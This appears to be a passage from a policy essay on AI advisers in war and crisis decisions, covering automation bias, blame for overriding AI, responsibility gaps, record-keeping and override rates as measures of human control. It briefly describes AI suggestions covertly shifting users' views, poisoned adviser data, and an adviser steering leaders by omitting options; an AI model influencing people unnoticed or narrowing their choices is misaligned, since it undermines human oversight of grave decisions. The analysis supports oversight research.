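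AI can also influence the officials who write the options paper. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about political and social questions while an AI suggested how to continue their sentences. Their views moved towards the AI's position, and most did not notice that the suggestions were biased. The shift was larger than when people only read the same suggestions as fixed text. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift. An official could therefore write a slanted options paper in good faith, believing that it reflected their own views.

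The tendency to ignore what is missing also affects people who check an AI's drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an earlier study in which physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by AI. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and roughly the same share of factual errors. AI checkers, unlike the physicians, had particular trouble with omissions, and five kinds of remedy, including different prompts and several votes per case, failed to make them usable. Asking a second AI what the first left out is therefore a weak substitute for an analyst who has read the file.

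Predictions can also narrow a person's thinking. Naito and Shirado (2026, *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*) ran a version of Newcomb's paradox with 1,305 people. In this puzzle, a person can take either a closed box alone or the box and a guaranteed reward, but the box contains money only if a predictor expected the person to leave the guaranteed reward behind. Some people who believed that an AI could predict their behaviour gave up the guaranteed reward, and the effect persisted even after the AI's predictions had repeatedly failed. Cabinet decisions differ from this puzzle, but an adviser that forecasts what the prime minister will accept might discourage officials from proposing anything else.

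AI can also lead people to consider more options. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), people weighing a personal decision talked to AI-generated versions of their future selves. When the system introduced a third option, consideration of alternatives beyond the original ones rose more than sevenfold. An AI adviser could likewise suggest another option to a prime minister who sees only mobilisation and surrender. But the new option came from the AI, so the result is also further evidence that people take up what an AI suggests.

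A government that uses AI to draft options can hardly avoid shortlisting them. Air University reports that in a US Air Force experiment on battle management, two companies' software each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is roughly 300 solutions per problem, more than any commander can read. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that commanders under pressure will receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options" that leave out creative, human-centred solutions.

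Asking people for more options can also take longer than asking software, and their options may be less viable. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a comparison in which software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while a human team took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's options were not fully viable, but Wright-Patterson Air Force Base reported that in a later experiment the best software reached 97 per cent viability, compared with 48 per cent for human staff. These were tactical problems with a fixed aim, such as matching weapons to targets. Human planners may have more to contribute in a strategic crisis, where an option can be viable and still be one that the leader would hate.

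### The cost of dissent

The uneven blame that Amoroso and colleagues point out can discourage officials from dissenting. Suppose an official would receive ten units of blame for wrongly overriding the adviser but only four for wrongly following it. If the official thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the adviser is wrong, the expected blame is 0.4 × 10 = 4 units for rejecting the advice and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for following it. Following the advice is therefore safer for the official's career, even though the advice is probably wrong. Rejecting it becomes safer only when the official is more than about 71 per cent sure that it is wrong.

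The best evidence on this comes from medicine. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) told 2,808 people in the United States and Germany about a cancer patient harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how reasonable the doctor's decision had been.

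| Dose the doctor gave | With the AI's support (US public) | Against the AI's advice (US public) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Americans rated doctors 0.42 points higher when the AI supported their choice, whichever dose they gave. In the German samples, the AI's support made a clear difference for only one of the two doses. Rejecting the AI's advice lowered doctors' ratings most when it had recommended standard care. When it had recommended something unusual, people rated doctors about the same whether they accepted or rejected the advice. If the same holds in government, officials will find it hardest to dissent when the AI adviser recommends the existing war plan.

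Studies of radiologists suggest something similar. *Fault Lines* (Garris, 2025) reports that people blamed radiologists more for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. Later research described by Penn State found that blame also depends on how the AI fits into the radiologist's workflow, so institutions may be able to reduce the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

There is weaker evidence that a machine shields decision-makers from blame better than a human does. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), people who handed a decision to a machine fared better after a bad outcome than people who caused it themselves, but handing the decision to another person gave no such protection. That experiment tested delegation, however, rather than advice. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) tested advice and found that slightly more responsibility shifted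 to a human adviser than to an AI, and that people punished the decision-maker equally in both cases.

Concern for reputation can also lead people to reject good advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants with reason to care about their image followed an AI 4.5 percentage points less often, even though they knew it was 85 per cent accurate. The answers they substituted were right only about 25 per cent of the time. A leader who wants to look independent may do the same. But the officials who would have to draft an alternative gain little from looking independent and could lose their careers. A prime minister can lower this risk by ordering one of them to prepare the case for another option, which makes dissent part of the job.

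### An AI adviser in a Taiwan blockade

Pressure to agree also builds within a group. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an exercise at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. Experts on technology and the region worked through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan and considered a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences.

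The AI assistant slowed the experts down. Before relying on its proposals, they wanted to know how it worked, why it recommended each action, and how its advice compared with that of the people in the room. Fake videos and uncertainty about whether China was using AI to make its own decisions could cause further delay.

Chivvis and Kavanagh thought that an AI adviser could also widen the debate. It could propose unfamiliar options, argue against the group's favourite, or check whether the group had missed a major alternative. This might counteract anchoring on the first option. But if the group thought the system nearly infallible, its members might converge on the AI's view. One expert compared its presence at a meeting to Henry Kissinger's. An analyst might hesitate to contradict such an adviser, especially when time was short.

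The department that builds the adviser may gain influence as well. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the best-funded departments to develop the most capable systems, and a system built by the Defense Department might recommend different actions from one built elsewhere. The adviser could then omit the foreign ministry's preferred option from the list before officials meet.

The exercise was a discussion among experts about an imaginary system, with no comparison group. The participants had good reason to ask questions because the tool was unfamiliar. A cabinet that had received accurate briefings from the same adviser every morning for a year would probably ask fewer questions.

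### Signs that the power to intervene is real

How much officials interact with an adviser is weak evidence of how well they oversee it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who used AI agents described prompting, approving actions and asking for repairs without thinking about the content, and no single behaviour reliably indicated good oversight. A government would need to look for several signs at once and choose ones that are hard to fake.

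| Sign | How someone could fake it | A version that is harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's staff receive the full list of options, with a reason for each cut | Pad the list with absurd options, or write the reasons afterwards | Planners who have not seen the list draft their own, and someone compares the two |
| Staff can alter a recommended plan and work out its new cost | Prepare a few variations in advance | The leader chooses the alteration during the exercise |
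| Staff can supply an option that the adviser left out | Have the adviser write it, or make it look unattractive | Switch the adviser off without notice and have another department check the estimates |
| The decision relies on a fact from outside the adviser's material | Add the fact to the record after the decision | Record the fact, its source and the time before the leader decides |
| Officials who wrongly overrode the adviser keep their careers | Publicise one dissenter who did well | Compare the promotions of all such officials with those of officials who wrongly followed it |

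The last comparison would take years, and few governments will have enough cases to make it reliable. The test with the adviser switched off is quicker and covers more, because staff who can still produce a workable set of options have kept the skills that three of the four powers depend on. They could still lack the authority to present those options to the leader, so the test should continue until the leader has an option that the adviser did not write.

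## Accountability for a decision prepared by AI

Suppose the prime minister had every chance to intervene, and still ordered a strike on the neighbour's brigades because the AI adviser reported that they would attack within the hour. Several hundred soldiers die. Captured orders later show that the brigades were on an exercise. People may then demand four different things, all of which go by the name of accountability:

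- liability, when a court or another state can demand a legal remedy, such as compensation or a prison sentence
- blame, when people judge that someone acted wrongly
- explanation, when someone has to give the reasons for the decision and for what went wrong
- removal, when someone can lose their office

A government can keep one of these and lose another. Parliament can vote the prime minister out that evening, so removal still works. But when members ask why the assessment was wrong, the prime minister can say only that officials had tested the adviser and that it reported an attack. Perhaps nobody in the government knows why the adviser mistook an exercise for an attack. Erskine and Miller warn that a state in this position may be unable to explain or defend its decision to go to war, or even fully understand it.

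Removing the prime minister without explaining the mistake leaves its cause in place. If the AI adviser was relying on rail traffic, it will make the same mistake for the next prime minister at next year's exercise.

An explanation can also come too late for a leader to be removed from office. Britain's official inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq could explain a good deal about the decision from minutes, letters and witnesses, but it reported in 2016, nine years after Tony Blair, the prime minister who took the country to war, had left office.

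An AI's assessment need not be harder to explain than a human one. Staff can rerun it without some of the reports to see how the result changes, but only if they have kept the exact model and its data. A leader's ability to explain an error in it therefore depends largely on what the staff saved.

It may be harder to establish that there was an error at all. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) argues that after a pre-emptive strike, an AI's reading of troop movements is almost impossible to disprove. This is slightly too strong, since captured orders or defectors sometimes settle the matter. When they don't, a review can judge how the leader decided but not whether the warning was true.

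### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is justly responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Combined and simplified, the argument runs:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
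2. The designers of a learning machine lack this control, because they cannot predict what it will do once it has learned from its surroundings.
3. The commander who sends it into battle also lacks control if the machine chooses its own targets.
4. The machine itself cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish something that does not suffer.
5. So nobody is responsible for the deaths it causes.

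Matthias thought society could not do without such machines and would have to adapt its morals and laws. Sparrow concluded that using them in war is wrong, because we owe it to the people we kill that someone can answer for their deaths.

The premise about designers is weaker for an AI adviser than for the machines Matthias had in mind. Those machines rewrote their own rules while operating, whereas a government can freeze one version of a model and test it. Sparrow also accepts that negligent designers are responsible, and that if designers disclose a limitation, responsibility passes to whoever uses the system anyway.

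Having a human make the decision mainly affects the premise about the commander. Sparrow considers comparing an unpredictable weapon to long-range artillery, where whoever orders the firing accepts the risk that shells will land off target. He thinks the comparison fails for a weapon that picks its own targets. But the comparison works for an AI adviser, because the adviser doesn't order the strike. A prime minister who knows the adviser is sometimes wrong and orders a strike on its advice has accepted the risk of error.

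Neither Sparrow nor Matthias thought that a human decision always closes the responsibility gap. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose screen marks aircraft as friend or foe with icons that an AI generated from radar data. The pilot decides whether to fire but relies on the icons being right. Matthias discusses software that diagnoses lung cancer, and considers having an expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejects this because the software was meant for places that have no expert. Governments have analysts, so that objection doesn't apply to them. But Matthias adds that supervision is impossible when a machine has better information than its supervisor or works too fast, and either could be true of a missile warning system.

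The prime minister is therefore responsible for striking on an uncertain warning, but perhaps not for the warning being wrong. If officials tested the AI adviser properly and an unforeseeable error still got through, it may be that nobody is at fault for the error. The same is true when a convincing liar deceives a careful intelligence agency. Sparrow's principle allows for such accidents, and rules out only methods of war in which typically nobody can be found responsible. How often AI advice leaves nobody responsible depends on whether governments assign responsibility for the advice in advance.

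In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already offers a way to distribute responsibility. That can work if everyone knows which part is theirs. A leader could also promise beforehand to take responsibility for any error the adviser makes. The promise would ensure that someone is held accountable, but it wouldn't give the leader any more control, so punishing the leader could still be unfair.

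### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation.

In March 1979, a relief valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The control room did not display the water level directly, so operators inferred it from a tank that remained full and shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters and the operators had relied on misleading control room displays.

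Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. They raised the nose so far that the computer classed its own readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American news coverage focused on the pilots.

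The operators and pilots did make serious mistakes, and a few selected accidents cannot show how common such misplaced blame is. Elish also gives a counterexample, in which the press blamed the computer after the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of being blamed immediately after a highly publicised accident.

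A mistaken strike would be very public, but the prime minister might not take the blame. It might fall instead on the analyst who cleared the warning or the official who presented it, because they were closer to the software and have less power to influence the story. An official who adopts the AI's assessment as their own is particularly exposed, although doing so would help to meet the tracing condition. Giving an official this role is fair only if they have the time, information and authority to withhold the assessment. A prime minister who demanded a new briefing every hour and left no time for checks should take much of the blame.

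### Striking first by mistake

Legal liability depends first on whether the strike was lawful. The United Nations Charter prohibits force, but Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some states believe this right also covers an attack that is about to happen. Self-defence must be necessary, meaning nothing short of force would stop the attack, and proportionate, meaning the state uses no more force than it needs to stop it. A strike based on a forecast of attack within ten days would probably fail the test of necessity even if the forecast were right, because the state could still telephone the other government or reinforce the border. The case for necessity is stronger when the warning is of an attack within the hour.

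The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful. It could not decide whether that held in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges were so divided that the president's casting vote settled the wording, as Amoroso and colleagues note.

The law is also unsettled for a state that honestly but wrongly believes it is under attack. A strict reading of Article 51 requires an actual attack, so a mistaken strike is unlawful however careful the state was. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) describes a shift in the law from states' intentions to the effects of their actions. It argues that AI reinforces this shift because opaque systems make it difficult, and sometimes impossible, to establish anyone's state of mind.

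A more lenient view excuses a mistake that was honest and objectively reasonable. In 1988, the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for such a mistake, and several states, including Britain, France and Germany, seemed to agree. The lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively accepted this excuse for on-the-spot reactions that leave no time to deliberate. A cabinet that had four days to check a forecast could not easily rely on this excuse.

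Under the lenient view, the state has to show that trusting the AI was reasonable. A leader who sincerely believed the AI's warning could still fail this test. For example, it would be unreasonable to strike on a single warning from the "95 per cent accurate" system described earlier, because only 28 per cent of its warnings were right.

Whether a government's reliance on AI advice is reasonable depends largely on what it did before the crisis. Erskine and Miller describe three scenarios by the lawyer Ashley Deeks in which autonomous systems start a war by mistake. In the first, the system is flawed; in the second, an adversary has poisoned it; and in the third, two states' systems provoke each other. The same failures can affect AI advice. A government that tested its AI adviser in realistic conditions and protected its data has a better excuse than one that did neither. If an enemy tampered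 with the data, the government might also plead force majeure, meaning an unforeseen event beyond its control. But the law denies that plea to a state that assumed the risk, and states already know that enemies may poison data.

It is less clear whose knowledge counts. Reasonableness depends on the information available at the time, but an analyst may have had the report that no field hospitals had moved while the prime minister saw only the adviser's summary. Since the state owes the compensation, there is a good argument that what its analysts knew should count against it. The state's mistake could then be unreasonable even if the prime minister acted honestly.

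Criminal liability is narrower. The International Criminal Court can try people for the crime of aggression only if they were in a position to direct their state's political or military action, and the court generally requires proof of intent and knowledge. A leader who sincerely believed a false warning would probably avoid conviction.

Using AI could also make a mistake more excusable. *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) argues that machine learning could make decisions about force more accurate but also create new dangers. If an AI adviser had clearly outperformed the government's analysts in relevant tests, trusting it might be more reasonable than trusting them. But the government would need the test results to prove this, so a state that cannot explain its adviser's error may also lose its best legal defence.

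### The people who install the adviser

Müller and colleagues divide the people involved with an AI adviser into developers, who build it; users, who receive its advice; and integrators, who fit it into a government's existing systems and procedures. Integrators explain the users' needs to the developers and the software's limits to the users. When something goes wrong, people tend to blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrators.

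Suppose an integrator connected the adviser to the railway data but not to the army's medical reports, set the level of risk at which it alerts the prime minister, and limited its summaries to two pages. These choices could produce a false alarm that doesn't mention the field hospitals, even if the developer's model works as intended and the prime minister reads the whole summary.

Müller and colleagues illustrate the problem with Japanese codes in the Second World War. Japan kept reusing the codeword "AF" for Midway, which helped the Americans discover where its navy planned to attack in 1942. A year later, Japan sent Admiral Yamamoto's full itinerary in code, and the Americans intercepted his plane and killed him. Müller and colleagues blame poor integration, because better training would have led users to change codewords and send less information. But codes are easier to judge than strategic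 advice, because a code has clearly failed if the enemy reads the message.

Integrators may also see a problem and be unable to fix it. Those who work for a contractor can lose their jobs if they contradict a minister. Integrators also cannot test different designs on large groups when the system has only a handful of powerful users. Müller and colleagues recommend mandatory training, regular discussions between integrators and users, and minimum standards for integrators' responsibilities. Their analysis is conceptual and does not measure how often integration fails, but it identifies decisions for which a government can make someone answerable. Amoroso and colleagues also call for explicit responsibilities at the design, deployment and operational stages.

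A private company may employ both the developers and the integrators. Parliament can dismiss a minister but not a company's engineer, so the company's contract should require it to keep its records and let its staff give evidence.

### What a reviewer could check

A government could begin by naming a person for each input to the decision and specifying what that person must record.

| Input | Who answers for it | What the record contains |
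|---|---|---|
| Model | The official who approved it for use | The exact version, its test results and its known failures |
| Data | The official in charge of the data feeds | Which sources were connected, and which were missing or late |
| Alert | The integrator who set the threshold | The threshold, and the date of and reason for the last change |
| Summary | The senior analyst | Every report available to the adviser, and which ones the summary used |
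| Options | The head of planning | The full list, with a reason for each cut |
| Briefing | The official who briefed the leader | What the leader saw and when, with the questions and answers |
| Decision | The leader | The leader's reasons, written down before the outcome is known |

A reviewer should also check whether each person named as responsible for an input had the authority to withhold or correct it. Suppose a decision used 20 inputs and 18 had a named person, but only 12 of those people had that authority. The government could claim that someone answered for 90 per cent of the inputs, but the reviewer should count only the 12, or 60 per cent. The other six people are potential "moral crumple zones", meaning they could be blamed for errors they had no power to prevent.

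AI could improve accountability by recording what its advice left out. If the adviser had access to 400 reports and used 25, software can automatically list the other 375, whereas human staff would rarely write down everything they left out. The reviewer could then find the field-hospital report and ask why nobody had raised it. To test whether the record is complete, an independent team could rerun the stored model on the stored data several times and check whether the warning reappears.

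Erskine and Miller describe the political scientist Sarah Logan's more pessimistic view. When bureaucracies deliberate about war, they produce documents such as minutes, and AI may replace some of these documented processes. Logan proposes using the rules of evidence from international criminal law to apportion accountability even when internal records are missing and nobody can be certain what happened. This would be a useful fallback, particularly because officials who expect an inquiry may avoid writing things down. A log can show that a warning appeared on the screen, but not whether the prime minister read and understood it.

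A review also needs power over the people and systems it examines. Erskine and Miller report a proposal by Mitja Sienknecht for an advisory AI oversight body. The body would help establish "proxy responsibility", in which designated people answer for outcomes that cannot otherwise be attributed to one person. An advisory body could identify those people, but it would need further powers to suspend the AI adviser, compel evidence from contractors and have officials dismissed or prosecuted. The review should also have a deadline, because the government may still be using the adviser that failed.

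### Secrecy and nuclear war

Governments will reasonably object that they cannot reveal how they decide on war, since an enemy who learned that the AI adviser relied on rail traffic could exploit it. Reviewers with security clearance could examine the records in private, but the public would then have to trust their findings. Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" fits this problem, because secret institutions would be using software that is itself hard to understand. To make tampering harder, the government could send a sealed copy of each record to a court or parliamentary body when it makes the decision.

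A more serious objection is that after a large nuclear war there may be no court, parliament or electorate left to hold anyone to account. The threat of losing office would also mean little to a leader who expected to be dead within the hour. Accountability after the event can therefore do very little to constrain the decision to launch a large nuclear attack, and meaningful human control over that decision has to depend on understanding, time and the ability to intervene.

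Accountability can still improve the preparations. After the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980, two senators investigated and Strategic Air Command changed its rules, although no war had occurred. A government could likewise investigate every serious false warning from an AI adviser and remove officials who ignored failed tests.

Records could also matter within hours of a smaller mistaken strike, because the government would have to persuade its neighbour that the attack was an error and that no more missiles were coming. A log showing the false warning and the order to stop might help prevent retaliation, if the government was willing to share it.

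## Override rates as a measure of control

A government that logs its AI adviser's recommendations and its officials' decisions can calculate an override rate, which is the share of recommendations that officials reject or change. If officials reject or change five out of 100 recommendations, the override rate is 5 per cent.

The override rate appeals to regulators because it is easy to collect and compare between departments, and seems to come from records that already exist. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee certain high-risk systems to be able to override them, while standards for testing compliance are still in development. The act does not cover military uses. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that a declaration of human oversight proves nothing, and therefore asks inspectors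 to check how often people reject and correct a system's outputs, why they do so, and how much time they spend.

Override records are often worse than regulators assume. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that software can detect an override only by linking a person's action to an earlier AI output, and many systems in use do not store that link. The link is harder to draw for strategic decisions. If an AI adviser recommends full mobilisation on Monday and the prime minister calls up half the reserves on Wednesday, someone has to decide whether that counts as an override.

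A leader may also face only one such recommendation in a term, so their override rate would be either 0 or 100 per cent. The measure therefore suits staff who handle many recommendations, or exercises that produce many.

### Two staffs with the same score

Suppose two staffs each receive 100 recommendations, of which 95 are right and five are wrong. The first staff rejects the five wrong ones. The second accepts those five and rejects five of the right ones.

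| | First staff | Second staff |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 of 95 | 5 of 95 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Right decisions, if each rejection reverses the result | 100 | 90 |

Two staffs might override an AI adviser equally often, even though the first mostly rejects bad advice and the second mostly rejects good advice. The second staff would have done better to follow the adviser every time, but a regulator who saw only the override rate could not tell the two staffs apart.

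The override rate mixes two rates that a regulator needs to see separately:

**override rate = (share of advice that is wrong × rejection rate for wrong advice) + (share of advice that is right × rejection rate for right advice)**

When an adviser is usually right, a change in its override rate mostly reflects how people treat its good advice. If 95 per cent of its recommendations are right, rejecting one more in every ten of the right ones raises the override rate by 9.5 percentage points, while rejecting one more in every ten of the wrong ones raises it by half a point.

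### Skill and suspicion

Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard way to separate the two rates. They developed it for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

In this theory, every recommendation causes an official some doubt. Wrong recommendations tend to cause more doubt than right ones, but the levels of doubt overlap because some wrong advice looks convincing and some right advice looks odd. The official rejects a recommendation when the doubt passes a threshold. Skill is the distance between the average doubt caused by wrong advice and the average caused by right advice. Suspicion is how low the official sets the threshold. An official who becomes more suspicious rejects more wrong advice and more right advice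 but gets no better at telling them apart.

If doubt follows a bell curve with the same spread in both cases, a simple formula gives the skill:

**d′ = z(rejection rate for wrong advice) − z(rejection rate for right advice)**

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. A score of zero means that the official rejects right and wrong advice equally often. Three invented staffs, again with an adviser that is right 95 per cent of the time, show how far skill and override rates can diverge:

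| Staff | Rejects wrong advice | Rejects right advice | Override rate | Skill (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 60% | 10% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Suspicious | 85% | 31% | 34% | 1.5 |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 |

The trusting staff and the guessing staff have the same override rate, although the guessing staff has no skill. The suspicious staff overrides almost three times as often as the trusting staff but is no more skilled.

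Suspicion can still be the right policy. Per 100 recommendations, the suspicious staff catches about 1.25 more errors than the trusting one but rejects about 20 more pieces of good advice. That tradeoff is a bad one for routine warnings, but it is worthwhile if following a wrong recommendation does more than 16 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which could easily be true of a recommendation to strike first. A government has to choose how suspicious it wants its officials to be, and it cannot make that choice from an override rate alone.

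### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tried to measure both rates in the most relevant military experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They tested 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, in May 2025, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The members of the public were also aged 25 or under and had attended university.

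Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they gave a first answer, received advice, and could then keep their answer or switch. In some rounds they received no advice. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described it as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomised whether the advice was right.

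Kahn and colleagues limited their main comparison to the rounds with AI advice among the five easier ones, in which participants could check the answer by eye.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

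The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all rounds, including those in which the error in question could not occur. The advice was right in some rounds, so 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate how often people followed wrong advice when they got it. The last row corrects for this with a separate analysis of 870 rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, attitudes to AI, age and sex. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public.

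The figures for right advice are much less useful, probably because Kahn and colleagues counted everyone who kept their first answer, including people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. That would explain why cadets were recorded as rejecting right advice in 229 of 516 rounds, or nearly nine times out of ten when the AI was right, since it was right in about half of the rounds. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence about the rejection of wrong advice but little about the rejection of right advice, and it cannot support the claim that people in either group under-trusted the AI more than they over-trusted it.

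It is also unclear why the cadets did better. In practice, they identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. The cadets still did better after adjustment for practice scores, so ability at the task may not fully explain the difference. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit, and AI changed rapidly in the three years between the two surveys.

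Cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent of the time when it was described as still in testing, whereas the description made no significant difference to the public. The researchers count this result in the cadets' favour, but it can also be read less favourably, because the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Trusting a tested system more is generally sensible, but an official who relies on a certificate needs to know that the tests behind it were good.

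A seven-second identification task is very unlike a strategic decision. The participants had a chart to compare the aircraft with, each round had a correct answer, and mistakes had no consequences. A prime minister deciding whether to mobilise has hours or days and staff to consult, but no chart to check against. The cadets' 8.3 per cent therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a cabinet would follow a wrong forecast. The experiment shows that researchers can measure the rejection of wrong advice when they control which advice is wrong, and that results from the general public may not carry over to people with military training. To find out how often its own officials would reject wrong advice, a government would have to test them on tasks like the ones they do.

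### The nine-country study

The results for the public come from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). It surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to find out who is most likely to defer to an AI.

People who knew least about AI switched to agree with it about 20 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. If the pattern holds for officials, a one-day course on AI could make them defer to AI more.

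Switching to the AI's advice is the opposite of overriding it, and has the same flaw as a measure. The people with the most background may have switched less because they recognised bad advice, or because they were stubborn. Horowitz and Kahn offer some evidence for the first explanation. Among people who had done badly when practising, the share who used the advice correctly rose from about 50 per cent to almost 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. People who had done well when practising also switched less often. Those with a perfect score switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got everything wrong.

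Horowitz and Kahn chose the aircraft task partly because relatively junior personnel do this kind of work, not senior White House officials. That made the public a reasonable stand-in for the people who would do the job, but it also limits how far the findings apply to leaders.

### The USS *Vincennes*

Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of people rejecting an automated system that was right. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and misjudged the plane themselves.

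Other accounts differ slightly, suggesting that Aegis supplied correct data but gave no verdict for the crew to reject. Aircraft transmit coded radio signals that help others identify them. Aegis picked up the airliner's Mode III signal, which both civilian and military aircraft use. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an operator also picked up a military Mode II signal from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas and wrongly attributed it to the airliner. The officer in charge of air defence accepted this because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both signals. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that sailors misread the radar data and passed faulty information to the captain. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the official investigation found the plane was climbing,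 although the first public statement had said it was diving.

In both versions, the crew replaced correct information with a false conclusion. A regulator who treated human disagreement with a machine as a sign of good control would have counted this error in the crew's favour.

The crew was right to make an independent check, but the check failed. The air defence officer had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule, and the sailor missed it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the two airports were in different time zones.

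The case also suggests that override logs can be incomplete. If Aegis gave no verdict, the crew had nothing to override, and an automatic count would have recorded no disagreement. The same would happen with an AI adviser that reports facts without recommending anything, or one that steers a leader by choosing which options to present.

### Overrides in courts, hospitals and child protection

Courts provide the best field evidence, because judges handle thousands of similar cases and some of the outcomes become known. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new offence, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of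 its recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

Overall, those overrides made outcomes worse. The researchers estimated that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants. About 69 per cent of the judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. The 10 per cent who beat the algorithm apparently did so by making good use of information it lacked. The weaker judges gave weight to details that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address, and became harsher after an unrelated defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

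Angelova and colleagues found that, in a real court, how often judges overrode the algorithm did not predict how good their overrides were. Like the two staffs in the table, the stronger and weaker judges overrode at similar rates, and they did so for defendants who looked similar on paper.

A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have offended, just as a government that mobilises never learns what would have happened if it hadn't. The researchers could get around this problem because cases in this court reached judges more or less at random. This let them use the lenient judges' results to estimate what would have happened if the strict judges had released the defendants they detained. Governments can't use this method, because they can't assign the same crisis to many different prime ministers.

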